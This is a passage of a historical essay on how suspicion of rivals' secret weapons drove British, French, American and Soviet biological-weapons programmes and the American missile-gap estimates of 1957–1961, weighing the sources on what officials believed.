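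Geissler's later study, as Davison summarises it, reached much the same conclusion, that German work was "sporadic, incomplete and largely unsupported by the leadership". Germany had no laboratory devoted to germ weapons until 1940, and in 1942 Hitler banned everything except defensive research. Some officials kept proposing attacks, and some scientists did offensive work under the name of defence, but Geissler does not think this amounted to an offensive programme. The Allies were therefore wrong about the size and purpose of German research, though not about its existence.

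The limited research Germany did was partly a response to reports about other countries. When German forces defeated France in 1940, they found records of the French programme that convinced the bacteriologist Heinrich Kliewe that germ warfare was practicable. Reports about Germany had spurred on the French scientists, so France's mistaken suspicion had helped to produce real evidence for German suspicion of France. This is close to the spiral that Schelling described, in which each side sees the other's precautions as a warning, except that Hitler's ban kept it from going further on the German side.

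### How far the belief was a motive

Britain is the clearest case of suspicion as a motive. The suspicion came before the decisions, and the people who approved the weapons gave it as their reason in secret papers, where they had little reason to misrepresent their motives to one another. The Chiefs of Staff did have a reason to stress their fears of 1940 when they recalled them in a September 1945 paper, because they were asking to continue the research.

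But few of these people seem to have been sure that Germany had a programme. Hankey's experts doubted the documents, and in October 1944 the sub-committee on biological warfare found "no reliable evidence" that an attack was imminent. They supported preparations because they could not rule out a German programme. Being attacked without any means of reply looked disastrous, while preparing was fairly cheap and broke no treaty, so even a slight suspicion was enough to persuade them.

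It is hard to say whether Britain would have built the weapon if it had not suspected Germany. Intelligence reports also mentioned Italy and the Soviet Union. An earlier episode suggests that officials cared at least as much about whether germ warfare could work as about what Germany was doing. In February 1917, when German agents were infecting animals, the War Cabinet asked its experts about germs dropped from the air. The experts thought the danger remote, and the Cabinet decided to do nothing, as Airminded's *Black death rain* recounts. The experts of 1934 had weaker evidence against Germany but took the danger more seriously, and the government kept looking into it.

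The programme continued despite better information. The October 1944 sub-committee thought that many of the reports probably came from propaganda about Germany's new rockets, yet it called cancellation "unwise" because an unprepared country might find itself in danger. The following month Fildes wrote that he doubted the risk was great and wanted to be released. After Germany's defeat the Chiefs of Staff asked to continue the programme in peacetime, arguing that an island was an ideal target, and the new Labour government agreed. By then the programme no longer depended on any belief about Germany, though it might not have begun without one.

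The order of events in France also fits, since reports about Germany preceded both the work of the 1920s and its revival in 1935. There is less evidence about who believed the reports. Trillat had studied the subject for years before he wrote his, and Davison cites the historian Olivier Lepick's view that the early programme owed more to the dedication of individual scientists than to "firm political will". The reports may have helped the scientists win support for work they already wanted to do. Ministers also had many other reasons to fear Germany by 1935.

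In the American case, the belief about Germany was probably only a contributing motive. The committee's finding that germ warfare was feasible, together with the threat from Japan, could well have been enough. In January 1946 a report to the War Department publicly justified the work by citing information about enemy scientists "secretly mobilising disease germs", according to Papers Past's *Offensive-Defensive Study Of Disease Germs For Use In War*. Officials may well have believed this explanation, but it left out much of what had persuaded Stimson.

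### Nerve agents and a mistake that may have restrained Germany

A government that believes its enemy has a weapon has reason to acquire it too, but also reason not to use it first. During the war Germany had nerve agents, a new and far deadlier class of poison gas, and the Allies did not. The chemist Otto Ambros later testified that in 1943 he told Hitler the Allies probably knew of them too, since the underlying chemistry had appeared in print. German leaders may have wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents, and some historians count this belief among the reasons Germany never used its own.

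The claim is plausible, but much of the evidence for it comes from Ambros, who was on trial after the war and had reason to say he had urged restraint. By the time of the conversation, Germany had already fought for more than three years without using gas on the battlefield, so the belief can at most have helped to keep an existing policy in place.

Grunden and Tuovinen think it likely that Hitler also held back because he feared retaliation in kind or because the practical difficulties of using such weapons outweighed the advantage. They give less weight to the popular explanation that he hated gas because it had injured him in the First World War, and point out that his regime used poison for mass murder. He could have feared retaliation without mistakenly believing that the Allies had nerve agents, because they had large stocks of older gases. Jones and Lewis recount that in July 1944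 Churchill proposed threatening Germany with gas to prevent the rocket attacks on London, but his colleagues talked him out of it. The German government would still have been right to worry that a gas attack would bring gas down on its own cities.

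## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the belief that America had one too

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons altogether, but secretly continued its germ-weapons programme after the treaty took effect in March 1975. The programme became the largest any country has had. Many of the people who worked on it believed that the United States was doing the same, although the United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. This false belief may have helped to cause the Soviet violation. British ministers had also prepared germ weapons because they feared that Germany might have some, but they broke no treaty by doing so.

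### The decrees and the treaty

The Soviet programme began in 1928 but was making little progress by the late 1960s. On 17 August 1967 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers issued a top secret decree that reviewed the evidence for a large and successful American chemical and biological warfare programme, and called for Soviet preparations to match it. Zilinskas takes this description from a former American intelligence analyst, who could not obtain the decree but found a reference to it in the index to the Central Committee's closed files. In 1967 the Soviet leaders were right that the United States had an offensive programme. It had run one since the Second World War, and no treaty forbade either country to do so.

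President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the army then destroyed its stocks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) recounts that Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, although negotiators had until then always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed this at first but changed its position in 1971. On 10 April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids the parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

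According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the very end of 1971, a few months before the signing. Zilinskas puts the decision between 1969 and 1971, and mentions a secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* dates the secret founding decree to 1973, as does the director of a participating Moscow institute in an interview that Zilinskas quotes. These may have been successive steps, with approval in 1971 and detailed orders in 1973. The difference matters because an event in 1972 could have influenced a decision made in 1973 but not one made in 1971.

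Zilinskas writes that the Soviet Union was already violating the Convention's main provisions when it signed. Strictly, the violation began in March 1975, when the Convention came into force. Soviet leaders therefore made at least two decisions, one to build a much larger programme and another to join a ban without giving the programme up. The belief that America also had a programme could have affected either decision.

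Biopreparat passed as a pharmaceutical agency and did some real pharmaceutical work, but it reported to a directorate of the General Staff. NTI estimates that the whole programme employed about 65,000 people at its height. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 of them and had about 38 facilities by 1990. The Ministry of Defence employed about 15,000 more, and about 10,000 scientists at the Ministry of Agriculture worked on weapons against crops and livestock. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start mass production if a major war with the United States seemed near.

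The programme became known after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its main laboratories, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. In 1992 Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. Leitenberg says nobody outside Russia knows whether or when it stopped.

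### Why the Convention had no inspections

Britain's draft treaty would have banned research too and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The British representatives were apparently furious, according to *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Wellerstein, 2012), which reports on a talk by Leitenberg.

One explanation for the lack of inspections is that they would not have worked, because the laboratories and equipment that make vaccines can also make weapons. Wellerstein, a historian of science, accepts this for research but doubts it for stockpiles, since tons of a weapon are hard to hide. There were probably political reasons too. The Americans had just given up biological weapons, which they considered of little military use, so they may not have thought a cheat would gain much. The Soviet Union was about to expand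 a programme that inspectors might have found.

Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat easily, and the United States had difficulty showing that it was not cheating. Nixon's government let American and foreign journalists watch it destroy its stocks. But this did not prove that the United States had no other stocks, and the Convention gave it no routine procedure for doing so.

### What the scientists heard

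Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for their 2012 history, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. All the interviewees who had worked in secret laboratories had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was doing offensive research and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought the briefings were slanted and appealed crudely to patriotism.

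Some people in the Soviet programme believed that America had one too. In his memoir *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), Ken Alibek, who was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992 and then fled to the United States, recalls that "we didn't believe a word" of Nixon's 1969 announcement. Alibek was about 20 or younger in 1969 and joined Biopreparat only in the mid-1970s, so his recollection is good evidence of what his later colleagues believed, but not of what anyone thought at the time of the announcement.

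Alibek's colleagues had some grounds for suspicion. An army medical unit at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the old centre of the American programme, was officially doing defensive work, but it grew every year and employed people who had once made weapons. Judging by press reports and congressional hearings, some prominent Americans were suspicious too. Soviet intelligence found no concrete evidence of offensive work, but Alibek and his colleagues discounted this because Biopreparat also hid its purpose. According to Wellerstein, they thought the Americans must be cheating because they would have done the same.

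In August 1972, four months after the signing, the Soviet health minister Boris Petrovsky led three other officials through former American weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. He later complained that the visit had been superficial. Nicholas Wade, who reported on it for *Science*, noted that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the army had left them. Wade wondered whether they suspected that weapons research was continuing. They may have, but he was guessing. Petrovsky may also not have wanted to publicly praise an example that his own government was not following.

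### The double agents

American officials had encouraged the Soviet mistake. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army passed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement, they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and says other government agencies did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the operation stopped by the middle of that year.

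One of the double agents was an army sergeant named Cassidy, whom the FBI set up to be recruited by a Soviet naval attaché in 1959 and who kept up the deception for about two decades. David Wise told his story in *Cassidy's Run* (2000). Cassidy's false information was mainly about nerve gas and was meant to lead Soviet chemists into fruitless research. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, repeats a claim that the operation instead spurred the Soviet Union to make deadlier weapons and encouraged it to break the Convention. Ramsay's source is a newsletter's report of a conference, so this is weak evidence.

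Dmitri Polyakov, a general in the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) who secretly worked for the Americans, also passed on false reports. In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000), the analyst who had traced the 1967 decree, asks whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever" in this deception. Soviet leaders intensified their germ-weapons work in January 1973, after they had received such reports. The timing is consistent with the reports having influenced them, but equally consistent with the leaders carrying out a plan they had approved in 1971.

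Ending the operation did not undo its effects. Wellerstein points out that a government can hardly announce that some of its rival's intelligence is fabricated and expect the rival to believe it.

Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that the disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the Convention. He had interviewed former officials of the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, as well as senior scientists from the programme. He had also seen Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which never mention the American reports. Neither source is conclusive. The documents begin about fifteen years after the decision, when officials had no particular reason to discuss what had prompted it. Few people knew of the programme around 1970, and Leitenberg's interviewees may not have been among them.

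He was more open to the possibility in the 2012 book he wrote with Zilinskas. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the book calls the operation "a horrendous mistake" and that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief, which gave the programme some of its impetus. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes the book's more specific suggestion that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax.

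The two positions can be reconciled. In 2014 Leitenberg was discussing whether the false reports caused the decision to break the treaty, while the 2012 passages are about how the reports may have affected Soviet beliefs and the size of one part of the programme. A government that has already decided to cheat may do so on a larger scale because it thinks its rival is ahead.

### The people who wanted the programme

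Soviet biology was weak in the 1960s because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Until 1964, biologists could not openly teach or practise it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted young chemist with good contacts in the West, saw how far behind the country was. He was also a keen party member, and in the early 1970s he became one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee.

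Ovchinnikov seems to have decided that the army was the quickest way to get money for biology. Pasechnik said that in 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov wrote to the Central Committee about the need to use the new biotechnology for weapons, modelling his letter on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme. Pasechnik had not read the letter but had heard about it from friends at the Academy of Sciences. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation. But nearly all the former weapons scientists whom he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win the leadership over, and several said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in germ weapons.

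Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the army and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the military side of the programme since the 1950s. Smirnov's own position was difficult because most of the highest officials at the Ministry of Defence thought nuclear weapons had made germ weapons unnecessary. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, later claimed that the military command had considered closing the programme. Nixon's decision may have made things worse for Smirnov, since it was based partly on the view that germ weapons were not militarily useful.

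A story that the Americans were lying would have suited both Ovchinnikov and Smirnov well. In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Ovchinnikov could argue that the Pentagon was likely to use genetic engineering to make new weapons, and Smirnov could add that the Americans had closed their laboratories for show and moved the work to universities and private companies. The GRU would have helped, because it routinely exaggerated American strength to win funding for projects its allies favoured. Sceptical generals would have found such reports hard to dispute.

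Much of this is informed guesswork about what Smirnov "probably" did. Zilinskas supports it with two articles that he thinks Smirnov must have seen. One appeared in a US Army journal in 1970 and discussed weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. In a Soviet army journal, such an article would usually have meant that the government approved of the idea, so a Soviet reader might easily have wrongly concluded that the American government did too. The other, by two retired Soviet generals, accused the Americans of having worked on "genetic weapons" for a long time. It came out in 1977, too late to influence a decision made in 1971, but it cites American budget documents from 1963 and 1970 that Smirnov could have known about earlier.

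If the reconstruction is right, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov used the claim that America had a biological weapons programme to justify the Soviet one, or as a pretext if they did not believe it. But the claim may have been a real motive for the generals they persuaded, who would otherwise have let the Soviet programme decline.

The General Staff had other reasons to want the weapons. It worried about China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969, and many of the former scientists thought China was the intended target. The General Staff also tended to want any new military technology that appeared in the West. Zilinskas thinks surprise was an important part of the appeal, because the Soviet Union would have powerful weapons that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against. Surprise is more valuable if the Americans really have stopped working on germ weapons,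 because a country with a large programme of its own would be better prepared.

Fear of an American programme also does not explain the weapons well, since a secret weapon cannot deter an attack. Leitenberg adds that the Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead for long-range missiles. Alibek, however, describes a 1988 meeting to plan the use of germ-armed long-range missiles against American cities. Leitenberg thinks this project existed but came to nothing.

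### What the leaders believed

Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the KGB and the GRU must have known that the Americans had stopped, because they saw the raw intelligence. Alibek came to believe the same of "the most senior Soviet officials", because good intelligence agencies had looked for an American programme and found nothing. Both infer what the leaders knew from what the agencies should have told them. But an intelligence chief whose agency finds no programme may conclude either that none exists or that the enemy has hidden it well, and Alibek's own colleagues believed for years that it was hidden.

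Even if the intelligence chiefs knew the truth, the people who made the decision may not have. Brezhnev, the party leader, disliked thinking about military questions and left most of them to the Ministry of Defence. Zilinskas therefore thinks the General Staff really made the decision. It depended on the GRU for its information, and the GRU had little reason to pass on good news.

Documents from the 1980s show more about what Soviet leaders knew of their own programme than what they thought of America's. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published Kremlin papers showing that Gorbachev's foreign minister, his defence minister and the Politburo member in charge of military industry all knew about and discussed the concealment. Gorbachev received a memorandum on the subject in May 1990 but went on denying to Western leaders that the programme existed. Alibek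 notes that in 1990 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB, was willing to trade the programme away. This would have been odd if he thought the Americans had a large programme of their own.

The belief came partly before the decision. The 1967 decree shows that Soviet leaders took the American programme seriously while it still existed, and false reports that it had continued reached Moscow before the end of 1971. But Soviet work on germ weapons was about forty years old by then, so belief in an American programme could explain only why the Soviet work grew and why it did not stop after the treaty.

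There are almost no private statements by the people who made the decision. The 1967 decree comes closest, but it predates Nixon's announcement. Ovchinnikov's letter, if Pasechnik described it correctly, was an attempt to persuade the leadership, so it is poor evidence of what the leadership thought. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that communists had to "string along with the capitalists for a while" and would meanwhile continue their massive military programmes to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. If the report is accurate, he sounds more like an opportunist than someone who wanted to cooperate but was afraid to. But he was defending his policy of better relations with the West against critics at home, so he had a reason to sound tough.

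It seems more likely than not that the Soviet Union would have expanded its programme even if everyone in Moscow had believed Nixon. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and American germ weapons appear in only one of them, as an argument that the biologists used. Another factor was that the leadership thought it could probably hide the programme, which was easier under a treaty without inspections. This conclusion is weaker if Smirnov's opponents were really close to shutting the programme down, because then the claim that America had germ weapons may have saved it.

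### The visits of 1991

In January 1991 American and British experts visited several of the Soviet laboratories they suspected, and their hosts denied everything. In December a Soviet delegation of thirteen scientists, officers, diplomats and intelligence men, including Alibek, visited four American sites. The trip came close to testing the belief that America had a programme too, because people who had held that belief for years could see the sites for themselves.

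Before the Soviet delegation left for the United States, a GRU officer showed them satellite photographs and pointed out suspicious structures. Alibek was impressed, and began to wonder whether his superiors had been right to preserve what they could of the programme. On the eve of the trip, Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told one member of the delegation that whatever they saw there, they should come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons. That member repeated the instruction to Alibek.

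At Fort Detrick the visitors asked to see a round building that the GRU had identified as a possible test chamber. It contained a heap of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. The colonel who led the military group tasted it and confirmed that it was salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and began taking down the ceiling tiles.

At first Alibek took every harmless answer as a sign that the technicians had rehearsed well, since he had directed Biopreparat's own deceptions. At Dugway Proving Ground in Utah he recognised a layout like that of a Soviet weapons plant, but the door fittings had rusted and there were no animals or cages. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas he found a dusty notebook on the floor of a disused building, and the last date on it was 1973. In another building, where workers had once filled bombs, biologists were doing medical research on transplants.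 He spent hours talking to them and came away convinced that the Americans had given up germ weapons.

The military members of the delegation saw the same things and were not convinced. One stopped the bus and climbed to the top of a water tower to inspect it. Alibek admits that secret work might have been going on elsewhere, but these were the sites the delegation had asked to see.

Alibek's account needs some caution. He wrote it after settling in the United States, where he later worked at the same company as the deputy commander who had shown him round Fort Detrick. According to Wellerstein, Leitenberg warns that some of what Alibek says is right and some is not. Still, Alibek describes himself unflatteringly, as having been thoroughly gullible, and the way he changed his mind is believable. He knew from experience what a working weapons plant looked like, and he would not have expected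 anyone to stage the rust and dust.

The delegation flew home on 25 December 1991, the day Gorbachev resigned. Alibek's conclusion did not become the official one. NTI records that after the visits the Soviet side accused the United States of continuing offensive work, the accusation Kalinin had asked for. Alibek left the army in January 1992 and fled to America later that year.

The visits therefore did little to change Soviet conduct. Gorbachev had already ordered production lines closed, but he acted under Western pressure and as the economy collapsed, not because anyone had persuaded him that the Americans were innocent. After the visits, as before, Kalinin and his supporters in the military tried to keep what was left of the programme. By then it gave thousands of people jobs, budgets and rank, and those who ran it had strong reasons not to learn that the Americans had stopped. Their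 resistance helps explain why the programme lasted, but not why Brezhnev's government had expanded it twenty years earlier.

### The Trilateral Statement and the accusations since

After further defections, the American and British governments concluded in September 1992 that the programme was continuing despite Yeltsin's order. That month they got Russia to agree to the Trilateral Statement, which was supposed to settle the matter through visits. Russia promised access to its military biological laboratories, and the three countries agreed to open non-military sites to one another.

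The military visits never took place, and the talks ended in 1996. NTI lists several causes, including disputes over how to conduct the visits and the difficulty of sustaining political interest amid more pressing business. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators, who he says wrecked the talks while Yeltsin paid no attention. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officials who had run the programme but left them in their posts, and some gained control of the commission meant to oversee its dismantling. Successful visits would have required these officials to expose their own work.

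Western aid programmes gained more access to the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, which admitted foreigners in return for help converting to civilian work. But three Ministry of Defence laboratories remained closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power in 1999, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission, and its official position has since been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

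Russia has also gone back to accusing the United States. From 1949 until the 1980s, the Soviet Union accused the Americans of using germ weapons, most famously in the Korean War. Leitenberg regards all of these charges as fabrications. His *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) traces the revival to senior officers who had run Russia's offensive programmes. The newer charges concern laboratories that receive American support. Most of these, he says, were once part of the Soviet weapons programme and became public-health laboratories with American money. He thinks the Russian government must know this and so does not believe its own accusations, which would make them a pretext in the strict sense.

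Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has made the same charge about laboratories there. That year it used the Convention's complaints procedure to ask the United Nations Security Council for an investigation, but did not get enough votes. In its annual compliance reports, the United States was still only questioning Russia's conduct in 2014, but in the 2020s it has stated that Russia has an offensive programme. The American charge is better supported than the Russian one, given the Soviet record and the refusal to admit visitors to the three laboratories, but that refusal does not prove what goes on inside them.

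## The missile gap, 1957–1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was secretly building hundreds of long-range missiles and would soon have far more than the United States. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had only four launchers. No treaty limited missiles in those years (an informal pause in nuclear testing did not cover them), so this case, like the wartime germ weapons case, is about arming rather than violations. It can show how belief in a rival's hidden build-up leads a government to arm, and whether the government stops when the belief proves false.

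### The estimates

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October a rocket of the same type launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November a committee of outside advisers under Rowan Gaither warned President Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could have a "significant" ICBM force by the end of 1959, which would leave American bombers open to surprise attack. The report was top secret, but some of its conclusions soon reached the press, as RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* recounts.

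The government's own figures came from National Intelligence Estimates. A board under the director of the CIA drafted these from contributions by all the intelligence agencies, including those of the State Department and the armed services. Any agency that disagreed could add a footnote. Analysts had expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, but after the tests they moved to an earlier date. The CIA's *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957), a special estimate from that December, predicted up to ten prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The CIA thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first prototypes, and 500 within two or at most three years of them.

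Soviet testing then went more slowly than expected. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter from the early 1970s, a panel of missile experts had predicted 20 to 30 tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but there had been only 15 by late August 1959. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort, and the estimate of February 1960 accepted this. The estimate also counted launchers instead of missiles, since a missile without a launcher is of little use in the first hours of a war. It projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961.

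By August 1960 the agencies could not agree on a forecast, so they published three, ranging from 200 to 700 missiles by mid-1963, with 36 dissenting footnotes. In June 1961 they disagreed again, over how many launchers already existed. The main text of the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gave 50 to 100, the State Department 75 to 125, the Air Force at least 120, and the Army and Navy no more than "a few". In September a new estimate, which the State Department later published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut the figure to between 10 and 25.

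The table compares the main estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers with the CIA's later count, made after analysing the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s.

| | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| June 1961, main estimate | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
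| June 1961, State Department | – | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | – | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961, main estimate | – | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | – | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The February 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The June 1961 figure is in a way more striking, because it was an estimate of the present and was still more than twelve times too high. Even the September estimate was too high, although its forecast for mid-1963 was right.

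### Why the error lasted

Soviet leaders encouraged belief in a missile gap. In February 1959 Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". That June two of the CIA's best missile analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Such claims had worked before. In NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, a former NSA analyst recalls the Suez crisis of 1956, when the Soviet premier at the time hinted at a missile attack on Britain. The Soviet missile then in service could not reach England, but a British officer told the analyst years later that two of the four squadrons on Cyprus and Crete went straight home because of the threat.

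American analysts also had very little to check these claims against. Almost nobody outside the Soviet government could travel near possible missile sites, and spy planes had photographed only some of them. In a 1968 review for his superiors, which is part of the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz says the estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile sites did not mean that there were none. This was reasonable given how little of the country they had seen, but it also meant that they could find nothing for years without having to change their minds.

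Some American analysts noticed that something was wrong with the estimates. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, worked out from American experience that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Even a secretive state should have had trouble hiding work on that scale, but he found no sign of it. In April 1960 an interagency group reported that the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, was the only operational ICBM site. The existing estimate projected 35 launchers for that summer and remained in force until August.

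The Air Force instead took the same lack of evidence to mean that the Soviets must be hiding the missiles well. In June 1961 its intelligence chief was studying about 20 suspected missile areas, in addition to those he considered confirmed. He accepted that some might prove to be mistakes, but said that others would "undoubtedly" replace them. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, gave briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries, according to Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983). Such claims would have been hard to disprove with photographs.

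The early estimates also mostly described what the Soviet Union could build. Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that the Soviets wanted to destroy a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and expected to see that many. CIA analysts then noticed from the numbers on the planes' tails that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. By Kaplan's account, the Air Force dropped its bomber estimate after Sputnik but reused the number 500 for missiles.

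In January 1960 the Secretary of Defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. The new method was better, but it looked like a trick. Senator Lyndon Johnson called in the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to explain why the government had changed the "yardstick". In June 1961 the State Department still wanted estimates of what the Soviets could do. It argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force they could not rule out, which it put at 200 launchers. This argument has some merit, since a government has to plan for more than the most likely case, but people who hear only the highest figure may come to treat it as the expected one.

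Analysts also mistook the Soviets' continued testing of their first ICBM for a sign that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was enormous and could not be kept fueled for long, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

### Who gained from a high figure

The estimates matched each agency's interests suspiciously well. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would own most of the American missiles. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet tests, worked for the company that made the Atlas ICBM. Symington wanted to run for president in 1960 and used the charge against Eisenhower, as did John Kennedy, who won the election that year.

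The documents show this pattern, but they don't show that anyone knowingly inflated a number. Kaplan thinks Air Force officers were under constant pressure to make their figures fit the budget. That is plausible, but officers under such pressure could easily have come to believe their own figures. The politicians may have been sincere too. Kaplan says most Democrats in Congress heard only the Air Force's figures, and the former NSA analyst points out that Kennedy was repeating what the intelligence agencies then believed.

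A service's interest in the outcome was also a poor guide to whether its estimate was wrong. The Army and Navy came closest to the true number of Soviet missiles, but according to Kaplan, their colleagues ignored them partly because they so obviously stood to gain from a low estimate.

Stoertz gives a kinder account of the estimators, saying they would have preferred to give no numbers but had to because defence planners needed them. He was defending his own agency, but a February 1961 note by Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, supports him. Kent wrote that the evidence on Soviet production and deployment was so "fragmentary and equivocal" that he would rather pass over it completely.

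Eisenhower was sceptical. When the charges began to spread in 1958, he had his staff secretary find out what had happened to the Soviet bombers predicted earlier, and the answer made him doubt the missile predictions too. That August, Symington told him in person that the CIA was misleading him. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but did not tell him about the secret spy planes. Because he could not share the evidence for his doubts, his denials sounded complacent.

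### The U-2, Corona and Penkovsky

The U-2, a spy plane that flew at about 80,000 feet, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. It took excellent photographs of the missile test ranges but never covered most of the areas where operational missiles might be. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study that reprints Kaplan's chapter, reports that Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. The Soviets had complained about the intrusions, and some of his officials hoped to negotiate arms control. Stopping the flights may have been good diplomacy, but it also helped prolong the false alarm.

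On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 piloted by Gary Powers, and the overflights ended. Parkinson and Potter say that his planned route would have revealed the launch facilities at two suspected bases, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. That evidence might have cast serious doubt on the missile gap six months before the presidential election.

The replacement was Corona, a secret programme of satellites that returned their film to earth. It first succeeded in August 1960, after more than a dozen attempts. That satellite brought back more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, although the pictures were less sharp. In December a second satellite photographed an ICBM site. By the summer of 1961 analysts had ruled out many of the suspected sites and found three real ones still under construction.

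Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, had begun to spy for Britain and the United States. At his first meetings with their officers, in April 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted people to think he had a huge missile programme when he had almost none, but that there would eventually be many missiles. His report did not settle the matter, and the June 1961 estimate, issued three weeks after the CIA wrote it up, still gave 50 to 100 launchers.

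The September estimate was also based on incomplete photography. Analysts thought they had good coverage of just over half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be. But they now knew what a launch site looked like and that it took about two years to build. They could also see that the new sites were meant for a smaller missile that was still in testing. Together with Penkovsky's account, this evidence made a large hidden force very unlikely, although reaching that conclusion still required searching many areas.

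The Air Force still disagreed. It now claimed that the Soviet Union had about 50 launchers and gave four reasons, one of which was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy" pointed to a substantial missile force. Khrushchev was then threatening the Western position in Berlin and relying partly on his supposed missiles to make the threat credible, so the Air Force was treating his bluff as evidence that the missiles existed.

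### American orders before and after September 1961

The American build-up was well under way by then. After Sputnik the government started or sped up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. On 30 January 1961, ten days after taking office, Kennedy ordered faster work on Polaris, a missile that submarines could fire underwater. In March he announced a second acceleration, to 29 submarines with 464 missiles, according to *Promise and Power*, Deborah Shapley's biography of his defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

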